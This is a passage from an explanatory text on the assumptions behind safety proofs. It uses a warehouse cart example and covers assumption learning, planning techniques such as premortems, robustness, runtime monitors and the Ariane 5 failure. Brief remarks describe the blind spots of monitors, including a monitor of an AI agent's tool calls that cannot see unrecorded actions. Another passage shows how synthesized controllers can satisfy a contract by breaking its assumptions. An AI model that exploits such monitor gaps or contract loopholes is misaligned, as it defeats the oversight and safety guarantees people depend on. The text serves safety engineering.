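Computing the weakest assumption can require exploring every state of the component, and there may be too many to store. *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2003) describes a method that instead guesses an assumption and revises it repeatedly, using Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning a finite-state machine from questions and counterexamples. For each guess, the software first checks whether the component is safe under it. If not, the guess allows too much, and the counterexample shows what to exclude. If the component is safe, the software checks whether the rest of the system satisfies the guess. If it does, the proof is complete. If it doesn't, either the counterexample leads to a real violation, or the guess was too strict and the software relaxes it.

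Learning can stop before it reaches the weakest assumption, as soon as a guess is good enough for both parts. A learned assumption is therefore sufficient, but another environment could violate it and still be safe, so it is not a strict requirement for whatever later replaces the rest of the system.

It is less clear whether dividing a system this way saves effort. *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008) reports testing every way of splitting a set of example systems in two, with two verifiers and growing numbers of repeated tasks. The divided proof could handle larger systems than a proof about the whole in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. But Pasareanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) reported case studies in which learned assumptions made verification significantly more scalable. Their method starts with only some of the actions that the component shares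 with its environment and adds others when the proof needs them.

These results are compatible, because one study covered all possible splits and the other showed what can happen in particular cases. A good split probably matters more than the learning algorithm. The MongoDB protocol that Dardik and Kang verified also suggests that a well-chosen split can make a difficult proof possible. Even when a learned assumption saves no time, it still gives engineers a condition that is enough to keep a component safe.

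### Ranking a long list

None of these methods estimates how likely an assumption is to fail, so that estimate has to come from maintenance records, tests or expert judgement. On the cart's list, braking deserves attention before the speed limit, because brakes wear and gearing doesn't, and the wireless network comes last even if it fails often.

The consequences matter as well as the probability. A cart that brakes at only 1.2 m/s² hits a person 2.0 m ahead at about 0.6 m/s, while a cart that detects nothing hits them at 2 m/s, with ten times the energy. If energy is a fair measure of harm, this degree of brake wear would have to be ten times as common as a complete loss of detection to pose the same risk.

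Engineers should rank redundant assumptions as a group. If each of two sensors fails on 1% of shifts and the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of shifts. If every failure is caused by dust that disables both sensors, both fail on 1% of shifts, so the second sensor adds no protection.

For a long list, small doubts add up. Suppose a guarantee needs twenty assumptions and each has a 99% chance of holding throughout a given period. The probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, 20 × 1% = 20%. This limit applies however the failures are related, and the probability reaches it if no two failures ever happen together. If the failures are independent, the probability is

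1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If twenty assumptions each have a 1% chance of failing, and all the failures have the same cause, the chance that at least one assumption fails is only 1%. To keep the upper limit on that chance at 1% without assuming a common cause, each assumption would need a 99.95% chance of holding.

A minimal set helps here because assumptions outside it don't add to the upper limit. If the guarantee follows from eight of the twenty, the limit falls from 20% to 8% without any change to the system. When there are several minimal sets, the smallest is not always the best choice, since three doubtful assumptions can be riskier than ten solid ones. It also helps to identify the weakest assumption. If nineteen assumptions each have a 99.9% chance of holding and the twentieth has a 90% chance, the upper limit is 11.9%, of which the twentieth contributes 10 percentage points.

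### Only what the model contains

All these methods work only on assumptions that someone has already written into the model. The cart's original four assumptions pass every test: they are consistent, the proof needs each of them, and the weakest assumption about speed, reaction time and braking is a simple formula. Yet these tests do not reveal the earlier collision with a walking person, because software cannot delete or weaken an assumption that isn't in the model.

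Once someone adds the person's speed w to the model, the calculation is easy. The cart takes t + v/a to stop, and the person covers w(t + v/a) in that time, so the weakest assumption becomes

vt + v²/2a + w(t + v/a) < 2.0

With the worst values the original list allows, this becomes 1.5 + 1.25w < 2.0, so the cart is safe only if people approach it at less than 0.4 m/s, about a quarter of a brisk walking pace. Software could have derived that limit immediately, but only after somebody thought to include w.

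## Finding assumptions nobody has written down

Software cannot add a walking person to the model on its own. The original model represents the warehouse the same way whether the person ahead of the cart stands still or walks, so no proof or counterexample can distinguish the two cases.

The designers can't ask the software to add everything that is missing either, because a model leaves out endlessly many things. Somebody who knows warehouses has to pick the ones that matter. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation on project risk, describes unidentified risks as "implicitly assumed and unmanaged". Military planners, intelligence analysts and engineers have all developed procedures for noticing such assumptions. The procedures differ mainly in where people are supposed to look.

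### Assumption-Based Planning

Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a method that RAND developed for the US Army, which was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead. It starts from an existing plan and has five steps:

1. List the assumptions behind the plan, and keep those whose failure would force significant changes to it.
2. Set a time horizon, and find the assumptions that some plausible event could make false before then.
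3. For each of these, define *signposts*, which are events or thresholds that warn that the assumption is failing.
4. Plan *shaping actions*, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
5. Plan *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure.

In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls the assumptions that pass the first step load-bearing. This test is looser than the logical one because a planner judges, without a proof, whether the plan would have to change. The second step picks out the vulnerable assumptions. It needs a time horizon because every assumption fails eventually. The cart's brakes will almost certainly last a shift, but not ten years.

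Once the designers have dealt with walking, the cart relies on nobody approaching it at more than 1.6 m/s. A sensor log that shows people approaching at 1.5 m/s could serve as a signpost, since it gives a warning before anyone exceeds the limit. (The safety engineer Nancy Leveson calls similar warnings leading indicators.) A ban on running is a shaping action, and a bumper that cuts the motor on contact is a hedging action. In Dewar's example of a dinner date and an unreliable car, taking the car to a garage is shaping, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is hedging.

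None of this helps if the first step missed an assumption. Dewar and colleagues therefore suggest identifying the choices in a plan and asking what would have to be true for each to be right. For example, "We will stress offensive operations" reveals more about the Army's assumptions than "We will produce the highest quality soldiers", because the Army could have stressed defence, but no army would aim for low-quality soldiers.

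Dewar adds that assumptions people once stated can disappear into an organization's habits, especially if the plan has worked, and that a plan can create new assumptions. For example, if the designers fit a sensor that sees more than 3.5 m ahead, the cart then depends on a clear view at that distance. It also helps to show the list to an outsider and say that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. Dewar reports that some of the most critical implicit assumptions turn up this way.

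Dewar and colleagues read the draft of a future Army fighting doctrine, interviewed the people who wrote it, and agreed with them on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. In the sample they published, only the implicit ones were arguably important. One was that American long-range weapons would be effective. If they were not, the doctrine would be in serious trouble. The assumption that the Army would fight alongside other countries' forces was not important in this sense. The Army had spent a great deal preparing to do so, but its plans would not change if it fought alone.

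Dewar and colleagues concede that planners cannot know when they have found every assumption. They recommend repeating the exercise, because each round starts from the previous list.

### The Key Assumptions Check

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to state some of their assumptions. Its directive *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument". Analysts should state an assumption when it is the linchpin of an argument or bridges an important gap in the information. They should also explain what follows if it is wrong and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change their judgement. According to Sheen, in *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, the CIA manager MacEachin had promoted a similar practice called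 "linchpin analysis".

An analyst can state only the assumptions they are aware of. The agencies' training therefore includes a technique called the Key Assumptions Check, which a small group can do in an hour or two:

1. Write down the current conclusion.
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that has to be true for the conclusion to hold.
3. For each premise, ask why it must be true, when it might be false, and whether it was true in the past but may no longer be.
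4. Keep the premises that the conclusion depends on, and note what would show that one of them is failing.

The standard training example is the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington. Investigators at first worked on the assumption that the attacker was a white man who acted alone and drove a white van. The attackers were a man and a teenager, both black, in a blue car. The check could have helped investigators without their guessing the truth in advance, if they had noticed that little evidence supported the van and kept looking at other vehicles.

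### The premortem

Sometimes a member of the team already knows that an assumption is doubtful but does not want to say so. The psychologist Gary Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, proposed a meeting for this situation. (He is not the Klein of the seL4 paper.) Collins, in *The premortem*, summarizes the steps:

1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
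3. Everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness.
4. They take turns to read out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all.
5. The manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

Team members can explain a failure the leader has already announced without seeming disloyal, as they might if they objected to the plan. In one of Klein's examples, which Collins retells, a team was developing software for planning air campaigns. A previously silent member said the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers had a shortcut that would fix this, but had been reluctant to mention it.

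The technique works less well if people expect the list to be shared outside the group. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used premortems in the US government, worried that the results might leak to the press or Congress, so they ran the sessions quietly with a trusted group and kept no written record. They also warned that participants could use the exercise to weaken a strategy. For a safety guarantee, secrecy defeats much of the purpose, because whoever installs the cart needs to know which assumptions worried the designers.

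### Obstacle analysis

Van Lamsweerde, who described the handbrake and the A320's braking logic, also developed a more formal technique with Emmanuel Letier. Obstacle analysis starts from a requirement and works backwards to the conditions that would violate it. A condition O is an *obstacle* to a requirement G, given the domain knowledge D, if

O, D ⊢ not G

and O is consistent with D, so that it could actually happen. The analyst negates the requirement, uses the domain knowledge to find what could bring about the violation, and repeats this for each cause until the causes are specific enough to assess. The last step is to resolve each obstacle, for example by preventing it, making it less likely, limiting the damage or weakening the requirement.

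For the warehouse robot, G is "the moving cart touches nobody", so the negation is "the cart touches somebody while it is moving". The next step is to describe how that could happen. Let d be the gap between the cart and the person when the person first comes into the sensor's view, x the distance the cart then travels, and y the distance the person travels towards it. They touch when

x + y ≥ d

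This can happen in three ways: the cart can travel too far, the person can move towards it, or the gap can be too small to begin with. The designers' four assumptions limit x to 1.5 m but do not limit y, so their proof needs the missing premise that y is zero, meaning that the person stands still.

The third way reveals another omission. One listed assumption is that the sensor detects any obstacle 2.0 m ahead, but somebody who steps out from behind a shelf 1.0 m away was never an obstacle 2.0 m ahead. Even if the person then stands still, the cart travels 0.5 m before it starts braking, and it hits them at about 1.4 m/s. A longer-range sensor would not help, because the shelf blocks its view. The designers could make the cart slow down at the ends of shelves, or the manager could keep the shelves away from its route.

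The analyst can also check whether this list of obstacles is complete. If x is at most 1.5 m, y is less than 0.5 m and d is at least 2.0 m, then x + y is less than d and there is no contact. The requirement therefore follows from the domain knowledge and the absence of the three obstacles. But the list is complete only relative to the formula, which treats the cart and the person as two points on a line. The analyst would miss a cart that swings its rear corner into somebody while turning. The original calculation covered only where the cart stops. Starting from the collision helps because it involves both the cart and the person, so the analyst naturally considers what each is doing.

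### Defeaters

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety cases, records objections to the argument so that they aren't lost. These objections, called *defeaters*, are reasons why a claim might be false or a step might not follow.

For the cart, "the brakes may be worn" is a reason to doubt the claim that the cart slows down at 2 m/s². "The person may be walking" is a reason to doubt the step from "the cart stops within 1.5 m" to "the cart touches nobody", even if every stated premise is true. The second kind of defeater is the one that exposes an implicit assumption, so reviewers need to question the steps of an argument as well as its premises.

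The procedure for a defeater is short:

1. Attach the doubt to the claim or step that it threatens.
2. Investigate it, with an argument and evidence of its own.
3. If the doubt is mistaken, record why. If it is justified, change the system or the argument, or accept it explicitly as a residual doubt and explain why the risk is tolerable.

Refuted defeaters stay in the record, so a later reviewer with the same doubt can see how the team answered it, and can reopen it if circumstances change. Bloomfield and Rushby want the argument to become *indefeasible*, meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion. A team can get closer to this by looking for defeaters, but it cannot show that it has thought of every one, which is the same difficulty Dewar's planners face.

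### Whether the techniques work

If a group lists ten reasons for failure without a technique and thirteen with it, the three extra reasons may all be trivial. Few experiments have measured whether people find the assumptions that later prove false, even though this is what matters for a safety guarantee.

Advocates of premortems most often cite a figure from a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. They asked people to give reasons for an outcome, varying whether it was certain or only possible and whether it was in the past or the future. People who treated the outcome as certain gave about 30% more reasons, while whether it was past or future made less difference. Klein's article describes this as a 30% better ability to "correctly identify reasons", but, as Collins points out, the experiment did not assess the quality of the reasons.

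Later experiments measured how premortems affect confidence in a plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak and assigned them to five conditions. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. After the students proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) asked 53 students about a university's plan to make everyone change their email password within five days. Those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, group and individual premortems had similar effects on confidence, but a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

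Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Welton Chang, David Mandel and colleagues raised this objection in 2018 to structured analytic techniques in general, which include the Key Assumptions Check. They argued that the techniques push against overconfidence without checking whether analysts are already underconfident. They also argued that the techniques may add inconsistency, because each step depends on personal judgement, so two analysts who follow the same steps can reach different results.

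The objection about confidence has less force for a list of assumptions than for a forecast, because a missing assumption can lead to an injury, while an unnecessary one takes time to check. That time adds up, though, and Dewar and colleagues consider 2,000 assumptions clearly too many. The objection about inconsistency applies fully, but a possible remedy is to have several people make lists separately and then combine them.

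RAND's 2016 review of the same family of techniques found that the intelligence agencies had done little to test them systematically. In a small sample of intelligence reports, those that used the techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes and implications. This does not show that the reports were more accurate.

Gallop and colleagues came closest to measuring whether a method finds risks that planners missed. According to Collins, they divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. All the teams received the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew which serious risks the original planners had missed. The teams had 45 minutes to list risks and propose changes. A panel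 of experts then scored the lists for creativity and plausibility and checked which of the missed risks were on them.

The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both measures, and were better at finding those the original planners had missed. This is the best evidence that a premortem can reveal an assumption that matters. But the study had only 101 people, in at most 25 teams, all working on one scenario, so it is unclear how far the result extends to other kinds of project. Gallop's abstract reports that the premortem was better in three of the hypothesis tests, which suggests the advantage did not appear on every measure.

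There is also a little evidence about performance. In six timed field exercises with 52 Army cadets, teams committed fewer fouls when they used a premortem than when they used a standard military method, and took no longer. Comparisons with a simpler instruction, to imagine the worst case, gave mixed results. An experiment with 72 participants found no significant difference in the number of reasons they gave, but in a later one with 82, participants gave more reasons when they used the premortem.

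Reports from users are more favourable but harder to interpret. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US nuclear facilities, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site. It concluded that the technique was good at bringing out risks, but it had no similar projects without premortems for comparison.

Dewar says that a typical application of Assumption-Based Planning finds at least one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In late 2000, the method showed that a manufacturer's plans assumed continued economic growth, and a downturn came before the company had fully prepared for one. In 1987, it showed that a proposed military doctrine assumed that the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons, an assumption that later became more secure. Both assumptions were worth finding, but only the first turned out to be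 false. Dewar and colleagues accept that a planning method can't be proven to work in the short term, and suggest judging it by whether planners find it useful. This is a weak test, because planners can find a method useful without knowing what it missed.

Language models may make some of this searching easier. In the 2024 proposal CoDefeater, Usman Gohar and colleagues asked language models for defeaters to the safety arguments of two systems. The models produced some that experts had already recorded, as well as plausible new ones. Testers can use the recorded defeaters to count how many a model misses, but not to count those that both the model and the experts missed. Somebody who knows the system still has to decide which of the new suggestions are real. Models have improved a great deal since 2024 and can probably generate longer lists now, so it is more important to measure how many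 of their suggestions are correct.

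## What remains of a guarantee when an assumption partly fails

Even if a team finds every assumption that matters, one of them may be false on a damp morning, when the cart brakes at 1.9 m/s² instead of the assumed 2. Any violation, however slight, voids the proof's guarantee as completely as having no brakes would. Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, call this clearly inadequate, because nobody knows a system's environment completely at design time, so some violation is inevitable.

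The cart itself still does something definite. Suppose it is moving at 2 m/s when it detects a person standing 2.0 m ahead. After the 0.25 s reaction time it has 1.5 m left, so if the floor allows a braking rate of a, the cart reaches the person at a speed v given by

v² = 4 − 3a

If the right-hand side is negative, the cart stops before reaching the person. Braking at 1.9 m/s², it stops about 0.45 m short. At 1.3 m/s² it hits the person at about 0.3 m/s, and at 1.0 m/s² it hits them at 1 m/s. If the sensor misses the person altogether, the cart hits them at the full 2 m/s.

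The loss of grip is an example of *graceful degradation*, in which a small violation of an assumption causes only a small loss of safety. In the missed-detection case, the guarantee is *brittle*. A sensor that detects thousands of people and misses one has barely violated its assumption, yet the collision is as bad as if there were no sensor. The original theorem does not distinguish between these cases.

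Whether a failure counts as graceful depends on what we measure. If the sensor detects the person late, at 1.25 m, the cart hits them at 1 m/s, so a loss of range is graceful although a loss of detection is not. It also depends on how we measure harm. If grip limits braking to less than 1.33 m/s², the impact energy grows in proportion to the shortfall, but the impact speed rises steeply at first, so a drop from 1.33 to 1.30 m/s² is enough to cause an impact at 0.3 m/s.

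### Bounding the loss

Designers can prove a stronger theorem that covers the bad days as well. Control engineers have done this since 1989, when Eduardo Sontag introduced *input-to-state stability*. Let |x(t)| be how far a system is from its intended state at time t, and let d be a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The system is input-to-state stable if

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |d| so far)

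The first term is the effect of a bad start, which fades over time. The second is zero without a disturbance and grows with the size of the disturbance. *Input-to-state safety* applies the same idea to a safe region. A disturbance may push the system out of the region, but only by a distance that depends on the disturbance's size. With nobody in the way, the cart would stop about 4 cm past the 2.0 m mark when braking at 1.3 m/s² and 50 cm past it at 1.0 m/s².

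Engineers need a model of how the disturbance acts on the system to get such a bound, and the γ they can prove may be much larger than the real effect. The method also works only for disturbances that have a size. A failure to detect a person has no size unless the designers treat it as the largest possible error in the measured distance, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

### Counting failures

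Software often has no natural notion of distance, so computer scientists count errors instead. Much of this work concerns *reactive synthesis*, in which a program generates a controller from a specification. Ehlers notes that engineers who build safety-critical systems by hand usually make sure that some guarantees survive a violated assumption, whereas synthesized systems typically lack this robustness. Nothing requires a synthesis program to provide it, since any behaviour satisfies the specification once the assumption is false.

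Bloem, Greimel and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Robust Systems*, give the example of a server that must answer up to 1,000 requests per second within 0.1 seconds. When request number 1,001 arrives, the server may drop it, answer late or shut down, and all three satisfy the specification. To tell them apart, they define a system as *k-robust* if there is a constant c such that, at every point in every run,

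system errors ≤ k × environment errors + c

In a second example, two clients share a resource and are assumed never to request it at the same time. Bloem and colleagues compare three correct controllers. After a single double request, the first may leave one client unanswered forever, so it is not k-robust for any k. If double requests continue, the second eventually serves neither client, so it is 2-robust. In the same situation, the third always serves one of them, so it is 1-robust.

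The designer has to say what counts as an error and how serious it is, and the program then has to solve a harder problem than ordinary synthesis. The constant c is also a problem for physical safety, because it allows a fixed number of system errors however many errors the environment makes. A correct cart makes no errors while its assumptions hold, but after the first damp patch it could hit c people and still be k-robust. The definition suits systems that can recover from their errors, such as servers.

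Tabuada and Neider wanted a notion of robustness that needs no numbers from the designer. They start from linear temporal logic, a standard language for statements with "always" and "eventually", and replace true and false with five values. For "p is always true", the values from best to worst are:

- p is always true;
- p is false only finitely many times;
- p is true infinitely often and false infinitely often;
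- p is true only finitely many times;
- p is never true.

An implication is fully true only if the guarantee's value is at least as good as the assumption's. For example, if "the floor always has grip" fails only finitely many times, the implication is fully true only if "the cart always keeps its distance" also fails at most finitely many times. When the implication is not fully true, its value still shows which weaker guarantee the system delivers.

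Engineers can reuse their existing specifications, but the computation is larger. The standard method builds an automaton whose size can grow as 5ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ, where n is the number of parts in the formula. For ten parts, that is almost ten million instead of about a thousand. *Being correct is not enough* (2021) describes a restricted form of the logic that needs smaller automata. Later papers extend the approach. For example, Zimmermann's *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) extends it to systems with probabilities.

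The five values are too coarse for the cart. One slippery moment and a thousand collisions both count as "finitely many", and a braking rate of 1.9 m/s² violates the assumption as fully as having no brakes. The logic also doesn't distinguish one violated assumption from several. It is more useful for showing that a system recovers after a disturbance than for limiting the harm while the disturbance lasts.

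### The deviations a design tolerates

Changjian Zhang, David Garlan and Eunsuk Kang proposed measuring a design by the set of unexpected environments in which it still keeps its guarantee in full. Let A be the stated assumption and W the weakest assumption under which the guarantee holds. The tolerated deviations are then

Δ = W \ A

meaning everything in W that is not already in A. Rômulo Meira-Góes and colleagues later described deviations as extra moves that the environment can make, and looked for the largest sets of such moves that leave a system safe.

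For the cart, Δ includes a braking rate of 1.4 m/s² with everything else as assumed, since the cart then stops within 1.93 m. It also includes a reaction time of 0.4 s on its own, which gives 1.8 m. It does not include both at once, because the cart would then need 2.23 m. Separate safety margins for brakes and reaction time would not show that the combination is unsafe, which is a good reason to describe the tolerance as a set.

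W can take a lot of computation to find, as described earlier, and the resulting set may be too large for anyone to read. Membership in W is also binary. The guarantee can fail outside W, and Δ does not measure how badly.

### Weaker guarantees under weaker assumptions

Contracts can describe what happens outside W if the designers give the system several of them. A *layered contract* is a list of pairs, each with a weaker assumption and a weaker guarantee than the one before:

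(A₁ ⇒ G₁) and (A₂ ⇒ G₂) and (A₃ ⇒ G₃) …

Here is one for a person who stands 2.0 m ahead:

| The cart also needs | Guarantee at speeds up to 2 m/s |
|---|---|
| detection, reaction in time, braking at 2 m/s² | stops at least 0.5 m short |
| detection, reaction in time, braking at 1.4 m/s² | stops before contact |
| detection, reaction in time, braking at 1.0 m/s² | contact at 1 m/s or less |
| nothing | contact at 2 m/s or less |

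The last row depends only on the speed limit, so it still holds when the sensor misses somebody. The designers should therefore check whether a person could survive being hit by a loaded cart at 2 m/s. If not, they should lower the speed limit, because better brakes would not help in this case.

A layer can also give up performance instead of safety. On a floor that allows braking at only 1.0 m/s², a cart limited to 1.7 m/s stops within 1.87 m and touches nobody, but deliveries take longer.

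In 2010, Bloem and colleagues proposed a version that sets a minimum number of guarantees the system must still meet for any number of violated assumptions. The rule is simple, but it treats all guarantees as equally important, so a cart that delivers on time but touches someone would score the same as one that delivers late and touches nobody.

Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp developed *conditional safety certificates* for machines that connect to unknown machines in use, such as a tractor and the equipment a farmer attaches to it. Engineers work out several guarantees in advance and have them certified. Each guarantee has conditions about either what the other machine guarantees or what the machine can check about itself. When the two machines are connected, software evaluates the conditions and activates the best guarantee whose conditions are all true. This calculation is simple because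 the difficult safety arguments are already finished. The drawback is the work required beforehand. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, and any combination the engineers did not foresee gets only the weakest guarantee, or none.

### Monitoring assumptions during operation

A system using a layered contract has to know which layer applies. In *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) argues that an autonomous vehicle must continuously determine whether the conditions it was validated under still hold, and work out what any change means for safe operation. She adds that current world models predict well but usually do not represent such assumptions explicitly.

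A runtime monitor checks an assumption while the system operates and can trigger a *fallback mode*, such as a slower speed, a simpler controller or a call for human help. The fallback's own assumptions must still hold when the monitored one fails. For example, braking hard is a poor fallback on a slippery floor because it also depends on grip. The monitor must also detect the failure early enough for the fallback to work. If the cart measures grip only when it brakes for somebody, the measurement comes too late, so the cart would have to test its brakes regularly on an empty stretch of aisle.

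Monitors rarely give certain answers. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, let each monitor estimate the probability that its assumption holds, and combine the estimates according to the logic of the proof. Suppose the cart's monitors are 90% confident about grip and 80% confident about the sensor, and the proof needs both. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is

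0.9 × 0.8 = 72%

Averaging the two would give 85%, which cannot be right, because both assumptions cannot be more likely to hold than one of them alone.

The combined figure estimates the probability that the proof applies. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that when it is used to predict whether the system will be safe, its average error is at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃. The first two terms measure how often the system behaves safely outside its model or outside its assumptions, and the third is the error of the combined monitor. Overconfidence is easier to limit. The proof ensures safety whenever the assumptions hold, so safety is at least as likely as the assumptions, and a monitor that does not overestimate the probability of the assumptions does not overestimate the probability of safety either.

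The method was tested in simulation on a car that must climb a hill and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, both controlled by neural networks. When the assumptions failed, the car still succeeded in only 18% of cases and the vehicle stayed safe in only 6%, so a violated assumption was a good predictor of failure. The cart's original assumption, that it brakes at 2 m/s² or more, would be a poor predictor because the cart still stops in time at every braking rate between 1.33 and 2 m/s². A monitor for that assumption would raise many false alarms, and one for the weakest sufficient assumption would raise fewer.

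A monitor can be measured by how often it gives a randomly chosen safe moment a higher score than an unsafe one, with guessing achieving 50%. Multiplying the monitors' confidences achieved about 78% for the car, compared with 70% and 67% for its two monitors separately. For the underwater vehicle, it achieved 82%, only slightly above the better monitor's 80%. Ruchkin and colleagues also tried to make the monitors more cautious. This worked for the underwater vehicle, but for the car the predictions above 90% became less cautious. They suggest using such monitors as an early warning rather than as the final judge of safety. Their error bounds for the combined monitor cover only two assumptions and require them to be independent once the combined confidence is known, which is doubtful if one cause, such as dust, can affect both.

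ContrAgent, a more recent monitor described earlier, supervises an AI agent's tool calls. Its checks give definite answers because they concern recorded events, but this also means they cannot cover anything that isn't recorded.

Monitors cannot detect every violation. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) point out in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* that nobody can observe the failure of "this will eventually happen", because it might still happen later. A monitor that relies only on the cart's sensor cannot detect a person the sensor misses. Nobody builds a monitor for an implicit assumption, since nobody has thought of it. Monitors also depend on assumptions of their own. The conformal monitors that Li and colleagues discuss lose their error bounds when the data shift, which may be when the operator needs them most. Ruchkin and colleagues list monitoring the assumptions of other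 monitors as a longer-term goal.

### Systems that falsify their own assumptions

A system can violate an assumption itself, just as its environment can. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues imagine a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes, which makes the condition false.

A synthesis program can find the same loophole, because it searches for any controller that makes "if A, then G" true. In one of their examples, a server must grant every request in the next time step. The assumption is that the client keeps making requests but never repeats one before receiving a grant. A server that never grants anything satisfies this contract, because the client must then break the assumption, either by repeating its request or by waiting forever.

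One repair is to require the system to keep its guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its assumptions, much as Abadi and Lamport did for components that rely on each other. The useless server then violates the contract, because it misses its first deadline before the client has broken any assumption. But if the contract only requires the server to grant each request "eventually", there is no deadline to miss, and the useless server can satisfy the contract again.

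The repair also fails when the system breaks the assumption before it breaks the guarantee. Suppose the cart's contract assumes that the floor has enough grip, and a program chooses the cart's route. If the program chooses a route through a wet aisle, the assumption becomes false, and from then on the contract allows the cart to hit people. The repair doesn't rule this out, because the grip fails before the collision.

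Other researchers have therefore limited how a system may interfere with its assumptions. A *best-effort* system may force an assumption to fail only if no other system that achieves the guarantees could have avoided the failure at that point. An *assumption-preserving* system must never prevent the environment from meeting its assumptions. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) restricts the assumption itself, requiring that the environment have some strategy that fulfils it whatever the system does. The client in the example has no such strategy, so this requirement would rule out the contract before anyone built a server.

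Software can check this condition by swapping the roles of system and environment and testing whether a controller for the environment exists. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues consider the condition rather strong, since it rules out assumptions that are reasonable as long as the system cooperates. For the cart, it would require the manager to keep every aisle in the building dry. Designers can often divide the assumption instead. The manager keeps aisles 1 to 6 dry, which the cart cannot prevent unless it leaks, and the cart's guarantee includes staying in those aisles, so a proof can cover its choice of route.

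### The value of a proof with one false premise

Verification projects can take years and rest on long lists of assumptions. Murray and van Oorschot expect the resulting proof to keep some of its value if a single assumption fails, but they know of no way to measure how much, and doubt that anyone can yet begin to do so.

Guarantees whose proofs do not use the false assumption still hold, and software can often identify them. For the others, engineers can replace the false assumption with a weaker one that is true and check what they can still prove, as the layered contract does for the cart. A slippery floor leaves most of the cart's guarantee intact, while a hardware fault that corrupts a program's memory can undermine every guarantee about the program.

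Proving a design safe is also useful because people have to examine every part of the design, and they find defects as they do. In 1995, for example, Gavin Lowe found an attack that had gone unnoticed for 17 years on the Needham–Schroeder protocol, a well-known method for two computers to identify each other. Repairing such a defect improves the design even if an assumption of the later proof turns out to be false.

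Proofs also have drawbacks that remain when their benefits are gone. Murray and van Oorschot point out that developers often change a system to make it provable. Some of these changes stop real attacks, while others only help the proof. Benjamin Dowling and Kenneth Paterson added an extra message to WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted connections, so that they could analyze its two phases separately. Anyone who adopts the modified protocol has to send that message on every new connection, whether or not the proof's assumptions hold. The scheduler that seL4's developers introduced for their information-flow proof might even create new timing channels, which the proof does not cover. If the assumptions are false, a system changed in this way could be worse than one that nobody had tried to verify.

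What remains also depends on whether the assumption fails by chance or because of an attacker. A proof narrows the search for faults to its assumptions, so thousands of lines of verified code need no further inspection. This helps an attacker as much as it helps an investigator after an accident. When the seL4 developer Gerwin Klein explained the kernel's proof in 2009, he said that the assumptions are where an attacker would have to look. A damp floor makes the cart's assumption false by chance and usually only slightly, so a gradual bound on the harm is useful. An attacker who can choose how to violate the assumption will choose the worst case, leaving only the guarantees that do not depend on that assumption.

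## Reusing a component outside its assumptions: Ariane 5 and the Boeing 737 MAX

An assumption can become false because the environment changes, as the cart's does when the floor is damp. Engineers can also make an assumption false by moving a component that works well into a system with different conditions. The best-known example is the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996. Ariane 5 reused the guidance unit of its predecessor, Ariane 4, almost unchanged. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

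### How Ariane 5 lost its guidance

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the explosion to a single number, called horizontal bias, which the rocket's guidance unit calculates. This unit, the inertial reference system, measures the rocket's orientation and movement and sends the results to the main computer, which steers the engine nozzles. Before launch, while the rocket stands still, the unit has to align itself by working out which way is down and which way is north. During alignment it calculates the horizontal bias, which depends on the horizontal velocity it senses and indicates how precise the alignment is.

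The software converted this quantity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot be larger than 32,767. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the value was too large, and the following happened within about two seconds:

1. The conversion failed in the backup unit, which shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error.
2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit, with identical hardware and software, did the same.
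3. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data.
4. The main computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket's angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, rose above 20 degrees. The air tore the boosters loose, which triggered the self-destruct system.

### Decisions that were right for Ariane 4

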